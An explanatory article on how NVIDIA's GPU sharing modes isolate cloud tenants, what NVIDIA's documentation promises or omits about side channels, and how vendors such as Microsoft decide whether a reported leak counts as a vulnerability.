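# NVIDIA's stated isolation limits for shared GPUs and their use as a reason not to fix leaks

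## What do two users share when they share a GPU?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out thousands of similar calculations at the same time. GPUs were first built to draw images, but today they also train and run most AI models. NVIDIA is the leading maker. A data-center GPU is expensive, and a single program often cannot keep it busy. In *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, Bakita and Anderson found that an image-detection network used an average of 40% of the compute units on an NVIDIA card with 4,352 cores. Owners therefore put several programs on one GPU, and in a cloud data center those programs can belong to customers who know nothing about each other.

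NVIDIA supports four main ways of sharing a GPU: time-slicing, Multi-Process Service (MPS), Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) and virtual GPU (vGPU). It documents a different degree of isolation for each. Researchers have found ways for one user of a shared GPU to learn about another. When they report such a leak, the vendor can reply that it never promised to prevent it. How much weight that reply deserves depends partly on the hardware and which parts of it the two users actually share.

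Suppose a law firm and a clinic rent space on the same GPU from a cloud provider. The firm runs a language model that summarizes contracts, and the clinic runs one that drafts letters to patients. Both are *tenants*, customers whose workloads share hardware with those of other customers they have no reason to trust. The cloud provider is the *operator*, which chooses the sharing mode and assigns tenants to GPUs.

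### From a request to the compute units

When the clinic's staff ask for a letter, a program on the server's CPU sends their text to the GPU over the PCIe link, which connects the GPU to the rest of the server. The program then launches *kernels*, functions that the CPU starts and the GPU executes. A language model first processes the whole request ("prefill") and then produces the answer piece by piece ("decode"). Gu, Levine and colleagues found in *Behind Bars* that these two phases launch kernels in visibly different patterns, so a neighbor who can detect the launches could tell the phases apart.

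The kernels run on compute units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU from 2022, has 132 SMs, grouped in pairs and then in larger clusters. Each SM has its own small cache, and all SMs share the L2, a larger cache that holds 50 MB on the H100. The GPU's own memory, 80 GB on the card that Gu and colleagues tested, holds the clinic's model and the text it is processing. The L2 keeps copies of recently used data from that memory. Reading data from the L2 is much faster than reading it from memory, and any program can measure the difference by timing its own reads.

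The clinic's program runs inside a *context*, the GPU's counterpart of a process on a CPU. A context holds the program's memory allocations and its own address space. Each context has its own page table, which maps virtual addresses to physical ones, so the firm and the clinic can use the same virtual address for different places in memory. Looking up the page table is slow, so the GPU keeps recent translations in small caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found by experiment that NVIDIA GPUs have three levels of TLB. Each pair of SMs has its own first-level TLB, each cluster has its own second-level TLB, and the whole chip shares the third level.

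The sharing modes treat these parts quite differently. vGPU has two main variants, and they differ enough to need separate rows.

| Mode | Divided between tenants | Used by turns | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Address spaces | SMs | Pool of GPU memory, L2 cache, last-level TLB, PCIe link |
| MPS | Address spaces; SMs only if the operator creates fixed partitions | Nothing among MPS users | Pool of GPU memory, L2 cache, last-level TLB, PCIe link; usually SMs |
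| MIG | SMs, L2 cache, GPU memory and the paths to it | Nothing between instances | PCIe link; last-level TLB on the Ampere generation |
| Time-sliced vGPU | Address spaces and a fixed amount of GPU memory each | SMs | L2 cache, last-level TLB, PCIe link |
| MIG-backed vGPU | As under MIG | Nothing between instances | As under MIG |

### Time-slicing

NVIDIA GPUs use time-slicing by default when two programs share one GPU. Each program's commands wait in queues called channels. The driver puts the channels of one context into a *time-slice group*, and a hardware scheduler rotates through the groups. In Bakita and Anderson's worked example, each group gets 2 milliseconds. The firm's kernels have all the SMs for 2 ms, then the scheduler interrupts any still running and switches to the clinic's group. The scheduler switches early if the firm runs out of commands.

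The two companies take turns on the SMs, but both their models stay in GPU memory throughout, and the page tables keep each program out of the other's data. The L2 cache and the last-level TLB carry entries over from one turn to the next. The clinic's work pushes out some of the entries that the firm's work left there, so the firm's next turn starts a little slower. *A comprehensive evaluation of spatial co-execution on GPUs using MPS and MIG* (Villarrubia, Costero and colleagues, 2026) treats this pollution as an ordinary overhead of switching.

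Even when users take turns, they can use different parts of the chip at the same time. A GPU has separate engines for computing and for copying data, and Bakita and Anderson note that each engine can serve a different context at once. So the clinic's data can cross the PCIe link while the firm is computing.

### MPS

When the two companies take turns, the clinic cannot use the compute units (SMs) that the firm leaves idle during the firm's turn. MPS lets both companies' kernels run at the same time. A background program called the control daemon starts an MPS server, and programs that connect to the server become its clients. The server places all its clients' channels in a single time-slice group, which the scheduler treats as if it belonged to one program. NVIDIA's *Architecture* page says that clients submit their work directly to the GPU, so the server does not slow down each launch.

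Merging the groups can reduce their joint share of the GPU's time. Suppose a third program runs on the same GPU outside MPS. Under plain time-slicing, the firm and the clinic would together get two turns out of three. As MPS clients, they share one turn out of two, so their joint share falls from two-thirds to a half.

Bakita and Anderson read the GPU's configuration with their own tool and found that MPS clients keep separate page tables, which only the privileged part of the driver can change. MPS divides SMs much less strictly. An operator can limit each client to a percentage of the SMs, but this doesn't reserve any for that client. In one of their experiments, three clients each had a limit of 50%. When one finished, the remaining two kept sharing the same half of the SM pairs while the other half was idle. On Ampere (2020) and later GPUs, an operator can instead create static partitions,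 which reserve SMs for particular clients.

MPS is not well suited to two unrelated companies. By default, a server accepts clients from only one Linux user account at a time, so if the firm and the clinic have different accounts, the clinic must wait until all the firm's programs have exited. An operator can turn this rule off, but NVIDIA says to first make sure that the users don't need to be isolated from each other.

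### MIG

MIG divides the hardware itself into at most seven *GPU instances* that run in parallel. NVIDIA's *Concepts* page uses the A100, the first GPU with MIG, as its example. The A100's memory is split into eight slices of 5 GB, each with its own memory controllers and a share of the L2 cache, and its SMs are split into seven slices. An operator can combine slices only into certain sizes. The law firm could take a 4g.20gb instance, with four-sevenths of the SMs, and the clinic a 3g.20gb instance, with three-sevenths. Each company then has half the memory and half the L2 cache, whatever the other does.

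According to NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide*, each GPU instance also has its own ports on the chip's internal network, L2 banks, memory controllers and memory buses. However, an operator can subdivide a GPU instance into *compute instances*, which have their own SMs but share the parent's memory and engines. If the firm and the clinic were using two compute instances inside one GPU instance, they would be much less isolated from each other than the name MIG suggests.

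Even separate GPU instances share some hardware. They all use the same PCIe link. On Ampere GPUs, MIG divides the first two levels of TLB along with the SMs, but all instances share the last level, according to earlier experiments described in *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024). *PAGE404* (2026) reports that instances also share a set of hardware counters involved in moving pages of memory.

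MIG also adds overhead, which Bakita and Anderson measured at 6–15%. An operator can resize an instance only while it is idle, and a company whose model needs slightly more than one size provides must buy the next size up.

### vGPU

Cloud customers often rent a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. Software called a *hypervisor* runs several VMs on one server. NVIDIA's vGPU Manager works inside the hypervisor and creates virtual GPUs (vGPUs). The operator can attach one vGPU to the firm's VM and another to the clinic's. NVIDIA's *Overview* page states that each vGPU receives a fixed piece of GPU memory when it is created and keeps that memory until the operator destroys the vGPU. Inside the VM, a guest driver makes the vGPU behave like an ordinary GPU. This driver has direct access to the physical chip for operations where speed matters.

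In the *time-sliced* variant, the VMs take turns on the SMs. NVIDIA's *Changing Scheduling Behavior for Time-Sliced vGPUs and MIG-Backed, Time-Sliced vGPUs* describes three policies for dividing the time. "Best effort", the default, lets the clinic use cycles that the firm leaves free. "Equal share" gives each running vGPU the same portion. "Fixed share" bases the portion on how many vGPUs of that type could fit on the GPU. If three could fit, the firm and the clinic each get a third of the time, and the last third goes unused if no third vGPU is running. A turn lasts about 2.08 ms in NVIDIA's sample output, and the supported range is 1 to 30 ms.

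In the *MIG-backed* variant, each VM has a GPU instance to itself, and the two companies compute at the same time on separate SMs with separate portions of the L2 cache. A customer who sees "vGPU" in a cloud provider's catalogue therefore can't tell from that word whether two tenants take turns on the same L2 cache or each have their own portion. Two of NVIDIA's newer server GPUs also let several VMs take turns within one MIG instance. On those GPUs, the clinic's separation from the firm depends on whether the operator placed them in the same instance.

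### Five things that "isolation" can mean

People who call a GPU "isolated" may have any of five properties in mind, and no one of them implies the rest.

The most basic kind of isolation is *memory protection*, which means the clinic's program cannot read or write the firm's data. All four modes provide it through separate page tables. A *memory cap* limits how much GPU memory each company can take. Time-slicing by itself divides time but not memory, so the clinic could load a bigger model and cause the firm's program to run out of memory and fail, even though the clinic cannot read or write the firm's data. MIG and vGPU fix each company's amount in advance. MPS supports a cap, but the operator has to set it.

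*Crash containment* means that an error in one company's program leaves the other's running. MPS can protect memory without containing crashes. If a clinic kernel uses an address outside its allocated memory, the page table stops the access, and the firm's data stay safe. But the resulting fault can end every client's work on that GPU, including the firm's. Bakita and Anderson reproduced this on GPUs of the Hopper and Ada generations. A fault can also stop clients on other GPUs. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* gives an example in which client A uses GPU 0, client B uses GPUs 0 and 1, and client C uses only GPU 1. A fault in A stops all three, even though A and C don't share a GPU.

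Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*, showed that software can fix most of this weakness. They changed the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver so that it redirects the bad access to a dummy page and then stops only the program at fault. Memory faults of this general class made up 94% of GPU faults in a study of 2.1 million hours of H100 operation. NVIDIA's own driver, from version r610, partly contains a different class of faults, which arise in the SMs. Such a fault no longer brings down clients in other static SM partitions, although NVIDIA warns on its *Common Tasks* page that this does not cover every possible failure. Neither change divides the L2 cache, so a GPU can become much better at containing crashes without leaking any less.

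*Steady performance* means that the clinic's model runs at the same speed whatever the firm is doing. Villarrubia and colleagues found that MPS raised performance by up to 30% when programs were well matched and lowered it by around 30% when they competed for memory. MIG removed that competition. Time-sliced vGPU keeps the clinic's portion constant under the fixed share policy but not under best effort.

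The last property, *freedom from inference*, means that the firm cannot work out the clinic's secrets from traces that the clinic's work leaves on shared hardware. A *side channel* is a way to work them out from such traces. To use Prime+Probe, a common technique, on a TLB, the firm fills part of the TLB with its own entries, waits while the clinic's model runs, then uses the same entries again and times each one. A slow response means that the clinic's work pushed the entry out. The page tables still prevent the firm from reading the clinic's data, but repeated measurements can show which parts of memory the clinic's program was using and when. Secrets can also leak through hardware outside the GPU. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes an attacker on a different GPU in the same server who times reads from the server's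 main memory and infers how long a language model's answer was, or whether the model refused to answer.

A *covert channel* uses the same physical effects with a willing sender. For example, someone might plant a program in the clinic's system, where the network blocks it from sending data out. The program could load a shared component heavily to signal a 1 and stay quiet to signal a 0, while an accomplice at the firm times its own work and records the bits. Such a channel proves that signals cross the separation, but it does not by itself prove that a victim's ordinary work produces a signal clear enough to reveal anything useful. A side channel is therefore usually the more worrying finding for an honest tenant.

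Taking turns removes some of these routes. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) argue that when VMs never compute at the same moment, an attacker cannot rely on collisions between simultaneous requests and needs a component that retains traces from one turn to the next, such as a cache or a TLB. This is right for the SMs but seems too strong for the PCIe link, which they also name, because copying can overlap with another tenant's computing, and *Veiled Pathways* cites earlier work that built a covert channel between GPU VMs over that link. Kim, Lim and colleagues, in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, studied the timing variations the schedule causes and found that the schedule can reveal information too. A time-sliced vGPU with fixed shares can therefore protect each tenant's memory, cap how much memory each one uses and give each a steady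 portion of the GPU's time, and still let one tenant infer what another is doing.

All five properties concern the other tenants. *Confidential computing* is hardware protection meant to keep a workload's data secret even from the machine's owner, which in the example is the cloud provider. On NVIDIA GPUs, it gives a VM a protected environment that takes up at least one whole GPU or, in the configuration NVIDIA designed for sharing, a single MIG instance.

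## What does NVIDIA promise for each sharing mode?

An *isolation guarantee* is a vendor's published statement of what one user of a shared GPU cannot do to another user or learn about them. NVIDIA's guarantees are scattered across several manuals. NVIDIA may promise any of the five properties, deny it or not mention it. If NVIDIA denies a property, the cloud provider knows not to rely on it before putting the law firm and the clinic on the same GPU, but if NVIDIA doesn't mention it, the provider has to guess whether it holds.

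The main text on time-slicing is NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a page in the manual for the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's software for managing GPUs in Kubernetes. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across many servers. NVIDIA has a separate guide for MPS, which now covers driver r610. The MIG guide opens with *Introduction*, and NVIDIA also advertises MIG on a product page. For vGPU, NVIDIA compares the variants in its documentation for release 8.1.

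| Mode and document | Memory protection | Memory cap | Crash containment | Steady performance | Freedom from inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing, GPU Operator 26.7.0 | Denied, taken literally: "no memory or fault-isolation" | Denied: same words | Denied: same words | Denied: no guarantee of a "proportional amount of GPU compute power" | Not mentioned |
| MPS, guide covering driver r610 | Promised: "fully isolated GPU address spaces" | Promised if the operator sets one: "up to a preset limit" | Mostly denied: "a limited form of error containment" | Denied by default: a limit "does not reserve dedicated resources". Promised for SMs in static partitions | Not mentioned |
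| Time-sliced vGPU, release 8.1 | Promised: "Strong hardware memory and fault isolation" | Promised: "a fixed framebuffer" | Promised: same words as for memory protection | Denied in strict form: for use when "strict per-VM compute isolation is not required" | Not mentioned |
| MIG-backed vGPU, release 8.1 | Promised: "Strong hardware memory and fault isolation" | Promised: "a fixed framebuffer" | Promised: same words as for memory protection | Promised: "dedicated cache and memory bandwidth per instance" | Not mentioned |
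| MIG, current guide and product page | Promised: "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system" | Promised: "its own high-bandwidth memory" | Promised: "guaranteed QoS and fault isolation" | Promised: "one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients" | Not mentioned |

"QoS" is short for quality of service, which here means steady speed. A framebuffer is a GPU's memory.

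### Time-slicing and the meaning of "memory isolation"

Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods. An operator who turns on time-slicing configures Kubernetes to count one GPU as several *replicas*. With four replicas, a server with one GPU appears to have four, and Kubernetes can give one to the firm's pod and one to the clinic's, although all four are the same chip. NVIDIA writes that, unlike under MIG, "there is no memory or fault-isolation between replicas".

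This is wrong if taken literally, because each process has its own page table under time-slicing, as in every other mode. The clinic's program therefore cannot read the firm's contracts.

By "memory isolation", NVIDIA probably means something close to a memory cap, a narrower reading that fits the hardware better. NVIDIA makes the statement as a comparison with MIG, and further down the page it describes time-slicing as giving up MIG's memory and fault isolation so that more users can share a GPU. Beyond separate address spaces, MIG adds reserved memory. NVIDIA explains on its MIG concepts page that each slice has dedicated memory resources that limit both capacity and bandwidth. A time-slicing replica has no memory of its own. On this reading, the time-slicing page doesn't address memory protection at all.

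The vGPU documentation supports the same reading. VMs with time-sliced vGPUs take turns on the SMs much as pods do, yet NVIDIA says they have "strong" memory isolation. One clear difference is that each vGPU has a fixed amount of memory. NVIDIA's statements about vGPUs and pods are both true if "memory isolation" means reserved memory, but the statement about pods is false if it means separate address spaces. This isn't conclusive, because a VM also adds separation outside the GPU, but the two documents are hard to reconcile any other way.

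This ambiguity matters when someone reports a leak. Suppose the firm found a way to read the clinic's letters directly out of GPU memory. Taken literally, NVIDIA's denial would cover even that, although everyone would recognize it as a failure of the page tables. Because the denial is so broad, it is weak evidence that NVIDIA had considered any particular leak, such as one through the L2 cache, and had told operators to expect it.

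NVIDIA is clearer about performance. The GPU gives an equal share of time to every *process*, and a pod can start any number of processes. If the firm runs one busy process and the clinic runs nine, the clinic gets nine-tenths of the GPU's time, even though each company requested one replica. Requesting two replicas wouldn't get the firm more time. In NVIDIA's example, two pods request one replica each and a third requests two, and all three get equal time.

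NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* for the earlier GPU Operator 1.11.1 already contained this denial, in the same sentence about replicas. Before that sentence, NVIDIA asked readers whether people without MIG shouldn't be able to share GPUs "so long as memory and fault-isolation are not a concern". That came close to advice about who should use time-slicing. The current edition describes the trade-off but no longer includes this condition. NVIDIA also used to recommend a setting that rejects requests for more than one replica, and now explains the setting without recommending it.

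Operators can also combine the modes. NVIDIA's sample configuration splits a 3g.20gb MIG instance, the size the clinic had in the earlier example, into three time-sliced replicas. Tenants who share that instance have MIG's protection against everyone outside it, but only time-slicing separates them from each other.

### MPS

NVIDIA describes the limits of MPS in much more detail. The current guide promises "fully isolated GPU address spaces" without qualification. NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* (2025), the May 15, 2025 edition for driver r575, still covered GPUs from before the 2017 Volta generation, which the current guide no longer covers. On those GPUs, all clients shared a single address space, so a faulty kernel in the clinic's program could overwrite the firm's data without triggering an error.

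The "limited form of error containment" that NVIDIA promises only keeps a crash from spreading to GPUs that have no connection, through shared clients, with the one where it happened. Every client on that GPU receives the error, and NVIDIA leaves it to each client to exit. The MPS server accepts no new clients until all the affected ones have exited. So if the clinic's program crashed and the firm's program kept running after the error, neither company could start new work on that GPU until someone killed the firm's program.

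A client can also disrupt other clients without crashing. NVIDIA warns that stopping a program with Ctrl-C while its GPU work is still running may cause "hangs, unexpected failures, or corruptions" in other clients. Separate address spaces prevent the clinic's kernels from writing to the firm's memory, but NVIDIA evidently does not promise to protect the firm's results from every mistake at the clinic.

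NVIDIA has relied on these limits when answering users. In the developer-forum thread *Mps server meet sticky error when one process have segmentation fault*, a user reported that a crash in one process left the MPS server with a lasting error, and posted a short program that forced such a crash. Support staff reproduced the error, checked with an internal team, and replied that "this is an expected behavior" because MPS did not support any error isolation. The complaint was about reliability, not secrecy.

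Such an answer may change. A reply in another forum thread, *MPS Error Isolation*, said that NVIDIA was looking for ways to contain errors better, probably with some loss of performance. With driver r610, static SM partitions already keep some faults from spreading, and NVIDIA recommends them for deployments "where fault containment is more important than opportunistic sharing".

NVIDIA also says static partitions provide "spatial isolation between clients", but this refers only to the SMs, not the whole GPU.

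#### Several users on one MPS server

An operator has to switch on multi-user mode for the firm and the clinic to use one MPS server at the same time under separate accounts. NVIDIA's condition for using this mode is that isolation between users "can be safely disregarded". The server then treats every client as if it belonged to the root user, the account with full control of a Linux machine. All users share the same log files, and one user's crash may bring down another user's program.

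NVIDIA tells operators to disregard isolation between users in general, not just to expect the shared logs and crashes it lists. Nothing on the page suggests that the clients lose their separate address spaces, so the firm still should not be able to read the clinic's data. But of the current statements about MPS, this warning comes closest to advising against its use by strangers. A provider that turned on the mode for two unrelated companies would have little ground for complaint if one learned something about the other.

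However, an operator could easily miss the warning, which is on the guide's architecture page but not on the reference page for MPS v3, NVIDIA's new optional interface. The entry for the multiuser option in that reference, *MPS v3 Interface*, says only "Enable multiuser mode".

NVIDIA has started to use the word "tenant" when describing MPS. NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Memory Partitioning* introduces memory limits so that "a single tenant cannot monopolize the GPU". An operator gives each group of programs a soft limit and a hard limit. Suppose both companies have a soft limit of 4 GB and a hard limit of 8 GB. The clinic can use more than 4 GB while there is memory to spare. If the firm then can't get the memory it needs while below its own soft limit, the MPS server terminates a program that is over its soft limit, such as the clinic's, and the firm tries again. An allocation that would take either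 company past 8 GB fails immediately.

This caps memory much better than time-slicing does, but a tenant who borrows memory can lose a running program when a neighbor needs that memory. It doesn't change what the two companies can infer about each other.

#### The advice about cooperative processes

Until recently, NVIDIA also recommended MPS only for some kinds of GPU sharing. Its May 2025 guide limited the recommendation to "cooperative processes effectively acting as a single application", which would exclude the processes of two unrelated companies. The guide's example was an MPI job, a large computation, usually scientific, that runs as many processes exchanging messages.

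A copy of the page stored in March 2026 still has this sentence at the start of the section on memory protection and error containment. In the current guide, that section starts with the promise of isolated address spaces instead. The recommendation is also missing from the guide's front page and its pages on architecture, common tasks, the MPS v3 commands and memory partitioning, so NVIDIA appears to have dropped it.

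The exact date is hard to determine because the March copy comes from NVIDIA's Chinese documentation site, which may lag behind the main one. On the main site, NVIDIA's *Introduction* still described MPS in December 2025 as a service for "cooperative multi-process CUDA applications, typically MPI jobs". (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs.) The guide's current front page, NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service*, describes "co-operative CUDA multi-process and multi-application workflows". NVIDIA still uses the word "co-operative", but only in a description. That description no longer mentions MPI jobs, and it refers to several applications rather than to processes acting as a single application, as NVIDIA's earlier wording did.

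NVIDIA gives no reason for removing the recommendation, which it had based on the severity of the limitations in memory protection and error containment. The memory protection limitations applied to pre-Volta GPUs, which the guide no longer mentions. The error containment limitations are still in the guide, nearly word for word.

In 2025, a provider that put the firm and the clinic together would have been acting against NVIDIA's written recommendation. Now it would have to notice the multi-user warning, or infer a lot from one adjective on the front page, to see a reason not to. Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* remains closer to the old advice, suggesting MPS for "several cooperating workloads".

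The old recommendation didn't mention inference either, but it protected tenants indirectly by keeping unrelated tenants off the same MPS server. An operator who followed it faced little risk from side channels, because the processes of a single application rarely need to keep data secret from one another.

### vGPU: "strong" isolation for "non-strict" requirements

NVIDIA's documentation for vGPU contains a table that sets each variant's isolation beside the deployments it suits. NVIDIA published one version with release 7.2 and rewrote it for release 8.1. The main changes are these:

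| Variant | Release 7.2 | Release 8.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sliced vGPU | "Strong hardware-based memory and fault isolation", for deployments with "non-strict isolation requirements" | "Strong hardware memory and fault isolation", for "workloads tolerating shared compute time" |
| MIG-backed vGPU | "Strong hardware-based memory and fault isolation", for deployments that need "strong isolation, multi-tenancy, and consistent performance" | "Strong hardware memory and fault isolation", for "multi-tenant or SLA-sensitive setups" |
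| Several VMs taking turns in one MIG instance | Same isolation as MIG-backed vGPU, including dedicated cache | "Hardware isolation between instances"; within one, "similar tradeoffs to full-GPU time-slicing" |

(An SLA is a service-level agreement, a contract that fixes how well a service must perform.)

In the release 7.2 entry for time-sliced vGPU, NVIDIA described the mode's isolation as strong but the mode as suitable only for customers whose isolation requirements are not strict. These descriptions are compatible if isolation is strong for memory and faults but weaker in some other respect, which NVIDIA did not specify. The weakness could have been in performance, since the VMs compete for time on the SMs, or in what one VM might learn from traces that another leaves in the L2 cache. A cautious provider with two rival companies as tenants would have had reason to avoid the mode.

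In release 8.1, NVIDIA says that time-sliced vGPU gives good throughput when "strict per-VM compute isolation is not required". The caveat now covers only *compute* isolation rather than isolation in general, and the new advice is about workloads that can tolerate sharing compute time. The same provider would now conclude that the firm's model might slow down when the clinic is busy. It would see less indication that the firm might learn something about the clinic, even though the VMs still share the L2 cache and last-level TLB.

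In both releases, NVIDIA still steers customers with many tenants toward MIG-backed vGPU. This advice is useful, but it is not a warning about time-sliced vGPU. NVIDIA also accepts time-sliced vGPU in both releases for platforms where MIG-backed vGPU is not available, without saying that tenants on those platforms should trust each other.

The entry for VMs that take turns inside one MIG instance changed the most, and clearly for the better. In release 7.2, NVIDIA claimed that these VMs had the same dedicated cache and memory bandwidth as a VM with its own instance. That could be true only between instances, because the firm and the clinic would use the same portion of the cache if they took turns in one instance. In release 8.1, NVIDIA claims hardware isolation only between instances and recommends this variant where operators need hard boundaries between *groups* of tenants.

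NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU*, another page from release 8, is worded less carefully. NVIDIA says there that up to 12 VMs can share an RTX PRO 6000, with up to three in each of four MIG slices, and that MIG partitioning enforces the isolation. But MIG doesn't isolate VMs in the same slice from each other. NVIDIA also says that MIG-backed vGPUs run "without competing for shared resources", although they all share the PCIe link.

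### MIG

NVIDIA makes its strongest promises for MIG. In the current guide, it describes GPUs as "securely partitioned" and tells cloud providers with many tenants that MIG "ensures one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients". NVIDIA bases this promise on each instance having separate and isolated paths through the whole memory system. The guide already contained these claims in June 2025, and their wording has stayed stable while the MPS and vGPU texts changed. The promises apply to separate GPU instances, not to compute instances inside the same GPU instance.

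On the product page, NVIDIA goes further and calls each instance "fully isolated". The specifications list seven "Secure Tenants" for each of four Blackwell systems. In one heading, NVIDIA promises that customers can run workloads in parallel "securely". The text below it is mostly about reliability: each instance has guaranteed performance, a failure in one application does not affect the others, and different instances can do different kinds of work. NVIDIA discusses data secrecy further down, where it describes combining MIG with confidential computing.

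Even if NVIDIA promises MIG customers only freedom from interference, that promise is hard to separate from one about inference. A timing side channel such as Prime+Probe works only because the victim's activity changes the speed of the attacker's own operations. If the clinic's work delays even one of the firm's memory accesses, it has had a tiny impact on the firm's work. A guarantee that one client cannot impact another's work would therefore also rule out timing side channels.

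Read literally, the promise of non-interference rules out timing channels between MIG instances, whether or not NVIDIA mentions them. "Impact" could also mean only a slowdown that a customer would notice. The product page partly supports this narrower reading, because its example is a job that takes so much memory bandwidth that other jobs miss their latency targets, which one delayed memory access would never cause. Still, a cloud provider could hardly have inferred from the words "cannot impact" that small effects were exempt.

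The phrase about separate paths through "the entire memory system" raises a similar problem. NVIDIA's list of the separated parts includes cache banks, memory controllers and buses, but not the TLBs, and on Ampere GPUs all instances share the last-level TLB. A reader might expect that sharing from the list, but not from the word "entire".

### Side channels

NVIDIA does not mention side channels or covert channels in any of these statements about the four sharing modes. Neither term appears on the current page on when to use MPS, in the vGPU overview for release 8.1 or on the MIG product page. NVIDIA does discuss side channels in connection with confidential computing, a separate protection that the sharing modes do not include by themselves.

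The omission is striking because NVIDIA often describes limits in detail. It warns MPS users about Ctrl-C, shared log files and exactly which GPUs a crash can affect. It tells Kubernetes users that a second replica will not give them more computing time. A provider could take every warning into account and still not know that one tenant might learn about another by timing its own memory accesses.

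No sentence in these documents tells operators to expect such a leak, so when a researcher reports one, NVIDIA has to rely on more general wording, and some modes have more of it than others. Under time-slicing, NVIDIA would have to read "no memory isolation" as covering traces in caches and TLBs. For MPS, its best support is the multi-user warning and, in the older guides, the advice about cooperative processes. For time-sliced vGPU, it could cite "non-strict isolation requirements" in release 7.2, but the corresponding phrase in release 8.1 concerns only compute. For separate MIG instances, the general wording supports the researcher's position.

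## How do vendors decide that a reported leak is not a vulnerability?

A vendor's security team decides whether a reported leak counts as a vulnerability during *triage*, the sorting of incoming reports. NVIDIA is not the only vendor that cites documented limits at this stage. Vendors often judge reports by whether the leak crosses a *security boundary*, a separation that the vendor has committed to defend. A leak across any other separation may go unfixed even if the report is accurate in every detail.

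### The decision in steps

A vendor that sorts reports this way asks whether it has declared a boundary between attacker and victim, whether the attack crossed it, how severe the result is, and what drawbacks a fix would have.

Suppose the law firm and the clinic take turns on one GPU, and the firm estimates the length of the clinic's letters by timing its own memory reads. If the vendor has promised only that tenants cannot read each other's memory, the firm has not crossed the boundary, because it read only its own data and a clock, and the vendor can close the report. If the vendor has promised that tenants cannot learn anything about each other, the firm has crossed the boundary, and the vendor has to judge the severity. The length of a letter is much less sensitive than the diagnosis in it. The vendor also has to consider how a fix would affect performance. Emptying the L2 cache at every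 change of turn, for example, would slow down both companies' models.

Because the boundary comes first, the wording of a promise can settle a case before anyone has estimated the harm.

### Microsoft's criteria for Windows

The clearest written example is the *Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, published in September 2018 and last revised in October 2024. Microsoft asks whether a flaw violates "the goal or intent of a security boundary or a security feature", and whether it is severe enough. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance "where commercially reasonable". Otherwise, it normally considers the flaw for a later version of Windows, "though exceptions may be made".

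Microsoft's draft wording sounded firmer, asking whether a flaw violated a "promise" made by a boundary or feature that the company "has committed to defending", according to The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018). The later wording refers to a goal or "intent" instead. A goal is less binding than a promise, although "intent" might also cover attacks that the exact wording of a promise would miss.

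Microsoft names ten security boundaries and gives each a security goal. For example, one Windows process must not access or tamper with another's code and data without authorization, and the same applies to virtual machines under Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor. Anything Microsoft has not explicitly named is not a boundary by default, so a researcher knows in advance how Microsoft will treat an omission. NVIDIA's manuals do not address inference under any of the four sharing modes, and NVIDIA has published no comparable rule for interpreting that omission.

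Even so, the goals Microsoft lists for processes and virtual machines don't settle whether a process that infers another's secret through a side channel, such as cache timings, has "accessed" the other's data. Microsoft is more explicit about Windows' cryptographic functions, where its goal is that they "do not leak sensitive data".

The two questions also overlap. In its severity ratings for Windows, Microsoft defines one class of information disclosure as bypassing a security boundary to read information that was not meant to be exposed. A leak that crosses no boundary would not fit that class either, however much it revealed.

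Microsoft also calls some protections *defense in depth*, meaning that they make attacks harder but aren't expected to stop them. One example is the prompt that asks a Windows administrator to approve a change to the system. Microsoft explains in an older page, *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, that bypassing this prompt is not a vulnerability because the prompt is not a boundary. Microsoft still runs bug bounty programs for many defense-in-depth features, so it may pay a researcher for finding a bypass that it doesn't plan to fix in a security update.

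#### Windows Server Containers

A *container* runs a program apart from others on the same machine but shares the core of the operating system, the kernel, with them. Since January 2019, Microsoft has listed Windows Server Containers among the separations that are not boundaries. It says they are not for "hostile multitenancy", where tenants might attack each other, and recommends Hyper-V isolated containers for that. If the firm and the clinic each rented an ordinary Windows Server Container, Microsoft would not count a breakout by an administrator inside the firm's container as crossing a boundary, but it would if the container were Hyper-V isolated.

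Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an escape from the weaker containers in *Windows Server Containers Are Open, and Here's How You Can Break Out*. The team concluded that running code in such a container was as dangerous as running it as an administrator on the host. Microsoft worked with the team to understand the containers' limits.

Microsoft fixed some of these flaws anyway. Forshaw (2021), of Google's Project Zero, found four ways to gain extra privileges through Windows Server Containers, and Microsoft fixed them in March 2021. Unit 42 also described a Microsoft fix that closed the escapes known to be in use, and repeated Microsoft's advice to use Hyper-V containers wherever security depends on isolation between containers.

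Some of these fixes may not have been exceptions to the criteria. Microsoft now states that the normal Windows boundaries still apply to an application running under an unprivileged account inside a container, so an attack that starts from such an account may cross one of them. Microsoft revised its description of container security in May 2021, two months after fixing Forshaw's flaws. Still, it repaired a separation that it told customers not to rely on, even though its stated limit allowed it to leave the flaws unfixed.

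### Who decides what gets a CVE?

A vendor's decision about whether a leak in its product is a vulnerability is not always final. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability an identifier, which operators use to find out what they need to patch. The program authorizes organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign these identifiers. Many CNAs are vendors that cover their own products, and NVIDIA is one of them. GCVE's *CVE-2024-0107* (2024), the record for a flaw in NVIDIA's Windows driver, lists NVIDIA as the assigner.

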